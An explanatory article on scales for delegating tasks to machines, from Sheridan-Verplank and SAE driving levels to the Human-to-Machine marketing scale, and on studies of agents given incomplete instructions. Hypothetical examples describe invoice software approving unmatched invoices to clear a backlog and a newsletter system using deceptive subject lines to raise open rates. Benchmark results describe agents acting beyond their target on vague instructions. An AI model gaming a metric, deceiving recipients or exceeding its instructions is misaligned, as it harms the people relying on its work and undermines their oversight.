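# Scales for Deciding How Far to Delegate Tasks from Humans to Machines

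## What a delegation scale is and where it comes from

A delegation scale is an ordered set of levels for stating how much of a task a machine does and what remains for people. The levels range from people doing the work unaided to a machine doing it with nobody involved. Organisations use such scales to decide how much of a task to hand over and how closely to supervise the machine. The idea is decades older than current AI. Psychologists and engineers developed it for air traffic control, undersea vehicles and cars before anyone applied it to software that runs on language models.

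Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, split delegation into four degrees. Paying supplier invoices can illustrate all four. At the first, a clerk works alone, comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, then entering and releasing the payment. At the second, the clerk does the same work, but software warns of a repeated invoice number or a total that differs from the order. At the third, the software leads. It reads the invoice, finds the order and prepares the payment, and it asks the clerk for confirmation or for help when something does not fit. At the fourth, the software pays as soon as the invoice arrives, without anyone checking first. Lubars and Tan call the third arrangement "human in the loop", by which they mean that the human assists the software.

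A level is one step on a particular scale, and its number means little unless the scale is named, because scales are numbered differently. Level 4 is full automation on Lubars and Tan's scale but one step short of full automation on the scale car engineers use. On the oldest scale, from 1978, a machine at level 4 only makes a recommendation.

As a working definition, an AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as running code or sending messages. The field has no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and its use of tools.

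Inputs are the instructions, data, context and access that a machine needs for the task, which here are the order records, the approval rules and a login to the bank. Oversight covers human monitoring, approval, correction and stopping of the machine's work. Dependence is how much a correct and intended result relies on human correction or direction. Oversight can be high while dependence is low, as when a clerk approves a thousand payments that would have been right without the approval. Improvement covers how the machine's performance on the task changes through learning or updates, and who controls the change.

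A wrong action pursues the intended goal but fails through error, as when the software misreads a decimal point and pays a hundred times the sum due. A misaligned action pursues a goal the responsible people did not intend, as when a manager tells the software to clear the backlog and it approves invoices it cannot match because that empties the queue. A clerk may catch either kind of action, unless automation bias sets in, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. How bad the result is then depends on reversibility, or how completely and easily people can undo the effects. For example, a regular supplier will refund an overpayment, but a fraudster will not.

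### What a level applies to

A level applies to a task in a particular setting. One product may do several tasks at different levels, and a job consists of several tasks. The clerk who pays invoices also chases missing orders and argues with suppliers about damaged goods, and delegating the payments to a machine doesn't determine how far to delegate the other two tasks. The same task can also be harder in some settings than in others. Software that pays forty regular suppliers at fixed prices has easier work than the same software at a building firm that takes on new subcontractors every week. A rating must therefore come with its operating conditions, the stated circumstances in which it holds.

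In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, the levels describe the driving feature in use, not the car. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner may also switch everything off and drive at Level 0. Except at Levels 0 and 5, an accurate description of a feature gives both its level and its "operational design domain", SAE's term for operating conditions such as road type, weather, light and geography. Everyday usage is looser. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (Božović, 2026) applies the level to the cars of Waymo, the driverless taxi company. This is harmless as shorthand, but it leaves out where and in what weather the cars can drive themselves.

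Some scales rate the technology itself. ORNL's *Autonomy*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, adapts the SAE levels into six levels of "human-machine teaming", from manual work through "human as primary" and "machine as primary" to machine only. This is useful for cataloguing tools but less useful for delegating, because a tool that people are happy to let take the lead in renaming files may be a poor choice for deleting them. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, also start from the agent, but they account for the setting by telling users to reassess the agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or deployment context.

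Designers also cannot divide a task as finely as they like. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard on human factors, advises designers to automate either all of a well-practised sequence of actions or none of it. Automating only part of such a sequence does not improve performance and may make it worse.

### From Fitts's lists to the ten levels

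In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained two lists. The first covered what people then did better than machines: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases, and exercising judgement. The second covered what machines did better: responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine operations, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could use the lists to assign each function of a system to people or machines, whichever did it better. Lubars and Tan trace the study of "function allocation" to this work. In 2003 the FAA was still advising designers to automate only what machines do well and to leave users any task that needs flexibility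 in an unpredictable environment.

The lists are dated, since machines can now perceive patterns too. Updated lists would still have the fault of assigning every function entirely to a person or a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of people and computers sharing a control task, describes this either-or allocation as the traditional approach. Researchers had been discussing intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what is going on and can take over again when they must. In the invoice office, Fitts's method would assign the matching to the software and the disputes to the clerk, but it doesn't allow for a clerk who approves what the software has prepared.

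Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, supplied the missing middle. They were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles with manipulator arms and sensors, which people used to search for objects on the seabed and recover them. No robot could then do such one-off jobs by itself. The practical course was to add modest computer help while people kept the planning and the decisions, and that made the amount and kind of help a design question. Their answer was a ladder of ten levels. In the later wording that the FAA adopted, and counting from the bottom, they amount to this:

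1. The machine gives no help.
2. It lays out a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out an action once the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it judges that necessary.
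10. It acts entirely on its own.

The steps vary greatly in size. Moving from Level 5 to Level 6 changes what happens when the clerk doesn't respond. If the clerk is at lunch, the payment waits at Level 5 but goes out at Level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what a person learns afterwards, though that still matters to anyone who hopes to recall a bad payment. Liu and colleagues treat this scale as the origin of later graduated scales, including those for AI agents.

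### Rating four stages separately

The ladder begins once there are options to choose from and leaves out how they were produced. A clerk who picks one of three payments proposed by software has kept the decision, but all three may be bad if the software collected the wrong delivery note.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages and rating each one from low to high. Sheridan was thus revising his own ladder. Applied to invoices, the stages look like this:

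| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The clerk collects the invoice, order and delivery note | The software collects all three |
| Analysing it | The clerk compares quantities and totals | The software matches the documents and estimates the chance of fraud |
| Choosing | The clerk decides whether to pay | The software decides |
| Acting | The clerk enters and releases the payment | The software releases it |

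The four-stage model gives a profile instead of a single number. For example, two firms might each require a clerk to approve every payment before the software sends it, but one clerk has read the documents while the other sees only a summary that the software wrote. Both firms are at Level 5 on the Sheridan-Verplank ladder, yet the second clerk is much less likely to notice a mistake. The two firms get different ratings at the first and second stages of the four-stage model, which answers one of the objections to single ladders.

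Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice was important because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. Lubars and Tan point out that the criteria were about performance, such as capability, reliability and cost, with little room for what people would like to keep for themselves. The FAA likewise gave "information automation" its own rules. Under one of them, the system should show the user when data are incomplete, missing or uncertain, which is what the second clerk would need.

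### The SAE driving levels

The four ratings in the four-stage model do not specify who takes over when the machine cannot continue, or under what conditions the ratings hold. The definitions in SAE International's J3016, first issued in January 2014, cover both.

The definitions rest on what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. Choosing a destination or a time to travel is not part of the task. When the system fails or is about to leave its operating conditions, someone or something must perform the "fallback", which means either driving on or bringing the car to a safer state, for example by stopping on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE International assigns these roles as follows.

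| SAE level (2021 name) | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
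| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Each of the upper levels changes one thing. At Level 3 the machine watches the road, but the person must still take over when asked. At Level 4 the machine also handles the fallback, so the person may sleep. At Level 5 the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could, so it may still pull over and wait for a whiteout to clear.

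SAE International's revised *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026), published in September, replaces the old level names with longer descriptors, evidently because the old names did not convey the human's role well enough. Level 2, once "partial driving automation", is now driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". The change fits the history in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which describes how a document that began as shared vocabulary for engineers gradually came to cover human roles as well.

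These roles are the ones the design assigns. The manufacturer sets the level, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still the designated fallback, just as a clerk in the invoice office who clicks "approve" without reading is still the designated reviewer. A level of this kind shows who is supposed to be watching, but finding out whether they are requires other evidence.

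### Capability, autonomy and permission

SAE levels describe a system's autonomy (how far its makers designed it to operate without human involvement). A higher level does not mean that the system is better or more capable. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build. Autonomy is therefore distinct from capability (what a system is able to do), and both are distinct from permission (what an organisation allows it to do).

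All three differ in the following case. An invoice agent is able to read any invoice, open accounts for new suppliers and send money abroad. Its developers designed it to handle ordinary domestic invoices without human involvement and to pass everything else to a clerk. The finance director, who has had it for a month, lets it draft payments only, and a clerk releases each one. The director can widen this permission without changing the software, and a model update can raise the agent's capability without anyone having decided that it should do more.

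Test cars show the same separation. If engineers design a feature for Level 4 but road testing requires a test driver to supervise it, the feature is still Level 4 under J3016, and SAE International considers it a mistake to call it Level 2. The supervision requirement limits what the feature is permitted to do. A limit in capability does not automatically lower the level either, so a feature designed for Level 5 can remain Level 5 when it meets a particular road that it cannot handle.

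Common usage blurs these distinctions. SAE International does not use the word "autonomous" for driving automation. Roboticists had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to decide for themselves, but casual use broadened it to mean no more than "automated", and it no longer made clear whether a vehicle relies on outside help for important functions. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. That definition suits their purpose of collecting benchmarks, but in a deployment decision it could lead readers to treat a high score as a reason for less supervision. The scoring method of Liu and colleagues is more helpful here because it separately rates the degree of human supervision, the actions an agent may perform (from reading only to executing full transactions) and the systems it can reach. It therefore distinguishes an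 unsupervised agent that can only read invoices from a closely supervised one that can empty the account.

### Descriptive and prescriptive scales

A delegation scale can be descriptive, recording how people and machines share a task now, or prescriptive, setting out how they ought to share it. J3016 is meant to be descriptive. SAE International gives the example of a driving feature that sometimes relies on a remote person as its fallback. The feature does not meet the definition of Level 4, but this does not imply that it is unsafe. The 2026 edition includes a note that the document is not a safety standard. Legislators have still used the levels, and some US state laws define an autonomous vehicle as roughly one at Level 3 or above.

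The FAA's design standard uses the ten levels of the Sheridan-Verplank ladder both to describe automation and to limit it. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the standard specifies that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred course of action, which is Level 4. The higher levels are for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk. Under such a rule, the invoice software might pay the monthly electricity bill and report it afterwards, at Level 7, but only recommend a first payment to an unknown supplier abroad.

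The same number can be used to describe how far a task is delegated or to recommend how far it should be, so the two uses are easy to confuse. A manager who finds that software already pays nine in ten invoices at Level 7 has learned how the office currently works. Whether the software should keep doing so depends on how much a bad payment would cost and who would notice it in time, and the level doesn't measure either.

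## The Human-to-Machine Scale, level by level

Buyers of marketing software with AI in it often cannot tell how much work it will save them. Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, proposed a delegation scale for them in 2020 in *Introducing the Marketer-to-Machine Scale for Rating Marketing AI Technology*. He modelled it on the SAE driving levels and kept their basic question of what the person in the driver's seat still has to do. Roetzer and Kaput (2022), in *Marketing Artificial Intelligence*, gave the scale a chapter and added about two dozen questions to ask vendors. A reissue of the original post, the Marketing AI Institute's *Introducing the Human-to-Machine Scale™ for Rating Marketing AI Technology*, replaces "marketer" with "human" and changes little else.

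Roetzer wanted buyers to have something more reliable than a sales pitch. The Institute had profiled more than 70 vendors by then, and he had found immature products, inflated claims, and sales staff who could not explain what they were selling. His rule of thumb was that a product advertised as "fully autonomous" is not. Buyers should ask the vendor to specify what the machine and the marketer will each do, and to provide checklists of the work needed to set up and maintain the product.

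The scale has five levels:

- **Level 0, all human.** The software uses no AI and does only what someone has instructed it to do.
- **Level 1, mostly human.** AI handles certain aspects of the task, but the system relies largely on human inputs and oversight.
- **Level 2, half and half.** The system can manage most aspects of the task but still needs human inputs and oversight.
- **Level 3, mostly machine.** The system can operate without human inputs or oversight in select conditions. (The reissued post misprints this heading as "Mostly Human".)
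- **Level 4, all machine.** The system performs at or above human level without inputs or oversight, and the human only defines the desired outcome.

Four variables determine the level, and the Institute attaches a question to each:

- **Inputs:** What information does the task require?
- **Oversight:** How much training, monitoring and intervention does the system need?
- **Dependence:** How much human help does the machine need to reach its objective?
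- **Improvement:** In what way does the machine learn and get better at the task?

Roetzer thus counts training the machine as part of oversight. His question about dependence covers only whether the machine can finish a task, such as writing a newsletter, without help, not whether the result is free of mistakes.

### Rating a use case

A rating on this scale applies to one AI technology doing one narrowly defined task. The Institute does not rate companies or platforms. An email platform might choose, without human involvement, the hour at which each subscriber gets a message, and also offer a text generator whose every sentence needs checking. A single rating for the platform would mislead a buyer about both features. Diamond (2023), reviewing the book, describes the scale as a way to see how strongly a vendor's offerings might affect a business, which works if each offering gets its own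 rating.

Technical sophistication does not raise the level either. The Institute's example is Google Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a sentence while someone types an email. Its AI is very sophisticated, but a person has to begin the message, accept or ignore each suggestion, and decide when the email is finished. A much simpler program that chooses when to send emails based on when earlier ones were opened could rate higher on its own small task because it needs no human help.

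The level is also meant as a guide to cost, but a high level can be misleading. The Institute warns that a product will probably need a lot of time and information for planning, training and onboarding before it reaches Level 3. A marketing team that buys such a product may have more work in the first few months than before.

### One newsletter at five levels

The Institute illustrates the levels with an email newsletter, divided into ten tasks that pass one by one from the human to the machine. The two tables below reconstruct that example for a garden centre chain's monthly newsletter. The subject line, body text, recipients and send time come from a version that Roetzer described in 2022 on the Marketing AI Institute's podcast. The other six tasks are illustrative, as are most of the assignments, which follow the wording of the level definitions. "Both" means the machine proposes and the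 editor decides.

| Step | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Editor | Editor | Editor | Editor | Editor |
| Choose the topics | Editor | Editor | Both | Machine | Machine |
| Gather facts and prices | Editor | Editor | Editor | Machine | Machine |
| Write the body text | Editor | Editor | Both | Machine | Machine |
| Write the subject line | Editor | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
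| Choose pictures and layout | Editor | Editor | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Choose the recipients | Editor | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Check and approve | Editor | Editor | Editor | Machine for routine issues | Machine |
| Choose the send time | Editor | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Study the results | Editor | Editor | Both | Machine | Machine |

The four variables might then look like this, again as a reconstruction:

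| Level | Inputs | Oversight | Dependence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finished newsletter, a mailing list and a send time | The editor checks everything | Total | None, unless the editor changes the rules |
| 1 | The finished articles and past opening times | The editor picks from the suggestions | High, since the editor still writes the newsletter | The send-time model learns from new opening times |
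| 2 | A brief, current prices and past issues | The editor reads and corrects every issue | Moderate, since the machine can assemble an issue but not a reliable one | The machine reuses the editor's corrections |
| 3 | Standing access to stock and price data, and a definition of a routine issue | None for routine issues | Low for routine issues, high for others | The machine learns from clicks and sales after each issue |
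| 4 | The desired outcome | None | None | The machine improves without the editor |

A Level 0 newsletter still involves plenty of software. The email program inserts 20,000 first names and delivers 20,000 messages, but the editor has decided everything it does. Roetzer calls it ironic that marketers write all the rules for "marketing automation" by hand.

At Level 1 the machine takes over a few small decisions. Roetzer described moving from Level 0 to Level 1 as a way to cut ten hours of work a month to one. That is optimistic for this newsletter, because the editor still writes the articles, which probably takes most of the ten hours. Savings that large would require Level 2, where the editor mainly corrects drafts.

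There is good evidence that a machine can do the writing. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes three experiments in which Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu tested AI on an online wine retailer's daily marketing emails. In one, they compared emails by human writers with emails from a language model trained on the retailer's most successful messages of the past five years. The AI emails performed about as well as the human ones and cost far less. The garden centres could not count on the same result without a similar archive of successful emails.

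Level 3 depends on what the editor counts as routine. An issue about spring bulbs that are in stock at their usual prices would be routine, but one announcing a lawnmower recall would not, and a person or a system has to notice the difference before the email goes out. The Human-to-Machine Scale has no counterpart to SAE's fallback, so a buyer who is told a system is "Level 3" still has to ask whether it will stop, call the editor or send the bulb offers anyway.

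At Level 4 the editor might write only "get subscribers to visit more often". The phrase "without inputs" must mean without instructions from a person during the work, because the machine still has to fetch data for itself, such as the fact that a new branch opens in May. A machine at a higher level therefore needs fewer instructions but more access to data.

The Institute does not treat Level 4 as the goal and tells marketers they can get large returns without reaching it. In MarTech's *How agentic AI is changing the future of marketing*, the analyst Scott Brinker likewise rejects the idea that everyone must progress to full autonomy. He sees a good deal of value in partial autonomy, where agents handle specific tasks and people keep control of the rules and oversight.

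### The version for writers

In March 2025 Roetzer adapted the scale for writers. He presented the new version at an online writers' conference and explained it in episode 139 of the Marketing AI Institute's podcast. The numbers and most of the names are the same. At Level 0 the human is the sole creator. At Level 1 the author leads and uses AI for research, brainstorming and refining. At Level 2 the human and the AI are co-writers, and efficiency begins to count but the author's voice still matters. At Level 3 the AI probably writes the first draft, and a human adjusts and approves it. At Level 4 the AI writes with little or no human oversight.

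The scale's purpose has changed more than its wording suggests. In 2020 a level described what a product needed from its user. In the version for writers, it describes how much help a person wants, even if the AI could do more. Roetzer calls the choice "very subjective and personal". He estimated that 80 to 90 percent of his own writing, including his podcast commentary and talks, was at Level 0, because writing is how he comes to understand a subject. He thought Level 2 might be best for someone who has things to say but writes poorly.

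The meaning of Level 3 has also changed. When a machine drafts an article and a person revises and approves it, the original scale puts this at Level 2 because the system still requires human oversight, but the version for writers puts it at Level 3. Two colleagues discussing "Level 3 content" could therefore disagree about whether anyone reads it before publication.

SmarterX, Roetzer's company, restated this version with examples a year later in *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* (2026). The article puts essays, investigative journalism and keynote speeches at Level 0, and product descriptions and routine communications at Levels 3 and 4. It responded to a quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to passages by well-known authors. The excerpts were short and out of context, as critics pointed out, so the result is weak evidence of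 what readers would prefer in whole books. Roetzer objected that the more important question is when to use AI for writing, now that it writes well.

Foster (2024) also alters the scale in *AI Agents in Marketing*, a presentation for the trade association MMA Global, numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and omitting the four variables. Foster warns that vendors market some Level 3 systems as fully autonomous. These systems are Level 2 in Roetzer's numbering, and people still do about half the work.

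No known version of the scale has a variable for alignment or for the risk of a wrong action. The garden centres' newsletter would get the same rating whether it contained pruning tips or prices that the shops must honour. The rating would also stay the same if the machine, told to get more people to open the email, began using subject lines such as "There is a problem with your order". That would be a misaligned action, but it would look like a success because more people would open the email.

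### Applying the scale to real products

Diamond praises the book's frameworks, including this scale, as criteria that users can test in individual cases. But the Institute gives no thresholds or scoring rule, so two careful people could test the same product and reach different levels. "About half" could refer to steps, hours or decisions. If the machine does five of the ten newsletter steps, but those five used to take the editor twenty minutes, the product is at Level 2 when measured by steps and Level 1 when measured by hours.

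Roetzer came closest to a measurement in October 2024, in the Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 119*. He suggested counting "actions per intervention" for AI agents, meaning how many actions an agent takes before someone has to stop it or fix something, just as developers of self-driving cars count the miles a car travels before a human takes over. He could not imagine his Tesla going more than two or three miles on city streets without a human taking over, and he recalled hearing that the company was aiming for 10,000. Actions per intervention would measure how much an agent depends on people, but Roetzer did not say what number would separate one level from the next. The count also rises when people stop paying attention, since an editor who no longer reads the newsletter never intervenes.

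The variables can also suggest different levels. Suppose a program emails a frost warning to gardeners whenever the forecast drops below zero. It completes its task alone, with one weather feed and no supervision, which suggests Level 4, but it never learns anything, which suggests Level 0. The conflict could run the other way at a drug company, where a machine might write excellent newsletters from a one-line brief but a lawyer would have to read each one. The Institute does not say which variable should take priority, so a user who wants a single level needs a rule from elsewhere.

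The frost program poses another problem if it is a simple script with no AI. The Institute defines Level 0 by the absence of AI and the higher levels mostly by how little people do, so the script would be "all human" even though no human does anything once it is running. This matters little to someone shopping for AI products, but it makes the scale less useful for delegation to machines in general.

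Roetzer's 2020 post and its reissue wrongly give Tesla's Autopilot as an example of SAE Level 3. Autopilot is a Level 2 feature because the driver must keep watching the road. Roetzer put Tesla at Level 2 in 2022, and in 2024 he said the same of its more advanced "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A reader could easily make a similar mistake in marketing by concluding that a machine no longer needs an editor after it produces six good newsletter issues in a row, even though the vendor designed it on the assumption that an editor reads every issue.

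The Institute also stated in 2020 that most AI marketing products were at Level 1 or 2 and that Level 4 did not exist in marketing. Roetzer repeated this in 2022, and Foster still called the top level theoretical at the end of 2024. This is no longer true of every marketing task. New Digital Age reports that an AI agent at Compare the Market, a British price comparison site, tested 300,000 combinations of frequency, timing, channel and message to find the best way to reach each customer. The share of revenue from the company's own channels rose by 33 percent. The machine is at Level 4 or close to it in the narrow task of deciding when and how to contact a customer, because no human team could make that many choices one at a time.

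Some whole campaigns already meet half of the Level 4 definition, because they run without human oversight. The Agile Brand Guide's *Judgment only scales by design (and oversight)* (2026) reports that companies are taking people out of the loop and that "autonomous execution is already shipping end to end", faster than companies can learn to supervise it. Level 4 also requires performance at or above human level, and removing the supervisor does not show that a system has achieved this. The garden centres could hand their whole newsletter to an agent today, but to know whether they had reached Level 4 they would have to keep the editor on for a while and compare the editor's results with the agent's.

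## Inputs: what the machine must be given

Roetzer's question about inputs, what information a task requires, covers four things a machine needs: a goal and its limits, data, unwritten context, and access to accounts, tools and money. Suppose a building firm wants its invoice software to reach Level 3 on the Human-to-Machine Scale, where it would pay routine invoices without a clerk. A shortage of any one of these inputs can keep the software at Level 2, even if it has enough of the other three.

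The problem may be the limits, because the manager has told the software to pay invoices that match their orders but not how large a mismatch to ignore. Bricks rarely arrive in exactly the quantity ordered, so most invoice totals are a few pounds off and the invoices go to the clerk. Adding one instruction, such as "ignore differences under 2 percent", would fix this.

Even when the limits are clear, the data may be missing. Foremen sign delivery notes on paper and leave them in their vans, so the software has no record of what arrived until the clerk types in the quantities.

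Unwritten context is harder to supply. Everyone in the office knows that the director is in a dispute with the plumber and holding back payment on his invoices, but nobody has written this down. The clerk therefore has to check every payment in case it is for one of those invoices.

Finally, the software may have all the information it needs but a bank login that only lets it view the account. It can prepare correct payments, but the clerk has to release each one. The bank could change that setting in minutes, whereas collecting what everyone in the office knows could take months.

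Researchers divide what the machine must be given into different categories. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates goals, constraints, inputs and context. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses goals, context and constraints, and counts data as context. Neither paper has a separate category for access.

### How frameworks rate inputs

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) sets out a Human-AI Integration Framework for teams that share work with AI. One of its four ratings is structuredness (low, medium or high), defined as "How well-defined are inputs, constraints, and expected output?" In the paper's decision table, low structuredness keeps a task at Tier 1, where a person does the work and AI assists, or excludes AI altogether if an error would be serious. A good track record does not change this. In the paper's example of a software team, a security review rates low and stays with people.

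Bara advises caution, arguing that an AI agent cannot recognise when a task is underspecified in ways that matter. That is too strong, since agents do notice some gaps, but it is a sensible starting assumption. The rating depends on what the rater remembers, so a manager who has forgotten about the plumber would wrongly rate the invoices "high". It also leaves out access, and Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field.

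*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), provides a longer list. It defines eleven characteristics of a task but gives no scale for rating them, so the last column below is a separate assessment of what a firm could measure before deployment.

| Characteristic | Definition | Measurable before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How difficult the task is, often reflected in the number of steps and the reasoning required | Partly, by running old cases |
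| Criticality | How important the task is and how severe the results of failure would be | Only as an estimate |
| Uncertainty | How unclear the surroundings, the inputs or the chances of success are | Partly, from how much past cases varied |
| Duration | How long the task should take | Yes, in trial runs |
| Cost | The money or computing the task uses up | Yes, in trial runs |
| Resource requirements | The computing, tools, data permissions or human skills needed | Yes, as a list |
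| Constraints | The operational, ethical or legal boundaries of the task | Only the written ones |
| Verifiability | How hard and expensive it is to check the result | Yes, by timing checks on a sample |
| Reversibility | How far people can undo the effects | Mostly, by undoing test actions |
| Contextuality | How much outside information, history and awareness of the surroundings the task needs, and how sensitive these are | Partly, since the unwritten part is hard to find |
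| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of preference, not fact | Yes, by having two people grade the same results |

Resource requirements cover access, constraints cover the limits, and contextuality covers both data and unwritten context. Tomašev et al. point out that tasks with high contextuality expose more private information. Software that knows about the director's dispute can handle payments better, but it can also reveal the dispute to the plumber.

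Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measure how much a task depends on a particular piece of information by deleting it from the instructions, running an agent several times and comparing how the runs end. If the agent never succeeds, the information is "outcome-critical". If it sometimes succeeds but the runs end differently, the information is "divergent", and if every run succeeds with the same result, it is "benign". The researchers discard cases where all runs fail in the same way, because the deletion may have created a different but valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

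The building firm could try this by deleting the 2 percent rule and seeing what the software pays on last year's invoices. But the method works only for information that someone has written down, so the firm could not use it for the plumber, whom the instructions never mentioned.

### How agents handle incomplete instructions

Missing inputs do less damage if the machine notices and asks for them. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for rating agents' capabilities, rates this ability in tiers. At Tier 3 an agent recognises that "book a flight" does not give it enough information. At Tier 4 it questions the user until it has the route, time, airline and ticket class.

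*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested early agents by giving shortened versions of 500 bug reports to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The models rarely asked for the missing details unless the prompt told them to.

Later models vary widely in how often they ask questions. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On tasks that combined several online tools, agents asked a question in anywhere from 50 percent of runs (Gemini 3 Flash) to 97 percent (GPT-5.2). On software repairs, the range was zero to 81 percent, with the same models at the low and high ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 percent of runs on the online-tool tasks but only 11 percent on the repairs, so a firm cannot assume that an agent that asks questions on one task will ask them on another.

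Agents that write research reports ask for clarification less often. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, built on DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4, on research questions with the scope, technical terms and preferences removed. Depending on the agent and the question set, they asked for clarification in 0.2 to 18 percent of runs and showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 48 to 93 percent. In the rest, they stated an assumption and carried on. The answers met the original need 26 to 65 percent less well, but their citations were as accurate as before, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem. In one case, cutting "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about a drug for bleeding shifted the answer towards bleeding in the lungs.

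Asking helps considerably, though it rarely makes up for the whole gap. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required their models to ask, success rose by up to 74 percent over working in silence. Llama still reached only 54 percent of its own full-information performance, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent. These models are now well out of date, but Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer ones. On the online-tool tasks, their five models succeeded on 87 to 100 percent with full instructions, 39 to 47 percent with gaps, and 65 to 78 percent with gaps and a user to ask. (A success here means at least one in three attempts.)

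The results are much worse when the gaps appear only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. Four models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, passed 67 to 91 percent of the tasks with full information but only 1 to 39 percent when they had to decide whether to ask. The test is severe, because an agent that resolves four gaps out of five still fails.

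It also shows why checking the instructions beforehand is not enough. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. A manager checking the instructions for the invoice software would probably miss many gaps for the same reason.

Questions also take up people's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was sitting beside it or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions with the supervisor and 124 with the executive, and the improvement from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a useful question must be relevant to the task and the user must be able to answer it. The clerk, for example, could not say which database table holds the supplier records.

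### Which gaps do the most damage

Huang and colleagues tested each kind of gap separately. They took 48 tasks and ran five models, from the DeepSeek, GPT and GLM families, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. That made 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, but the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved by substituting the same system's results with full information. Averaged over all systems, the percentages were:

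| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | Not applicable |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Data and context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| The limits | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Most agents fail to finish a task if they aren't given the goal, and somebody will notice, but agents that aren't given the limits finish as often as ever and their work looks done. The zero result is partly due to the test's design, since the researchers judged agents by rules they had withheld. But a firm that forgets to mention a rule is in the same position, and the agent's questions are unlikely to reveal the omission, because agents seldom ask about limits.

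A vague target is also dangerous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,208 instructions for 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the stakes. The study tested five combinations of model and harness, with no human approving the steps. When an agent acted on an instruction that named its target exactly, it did the right thing and nothing more 68 percent of the time. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one", this fell to 9 percent. Vague wording about the action did less harm.

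The stakes had almost no effect on whether the agents acted. The agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64 percent when it would spread to a shared or live system. Depending on the combination, they touched the wrong thing or went too far in 27 to 46 percent of runs. Those runs made up more than half of the ones in which they acted.

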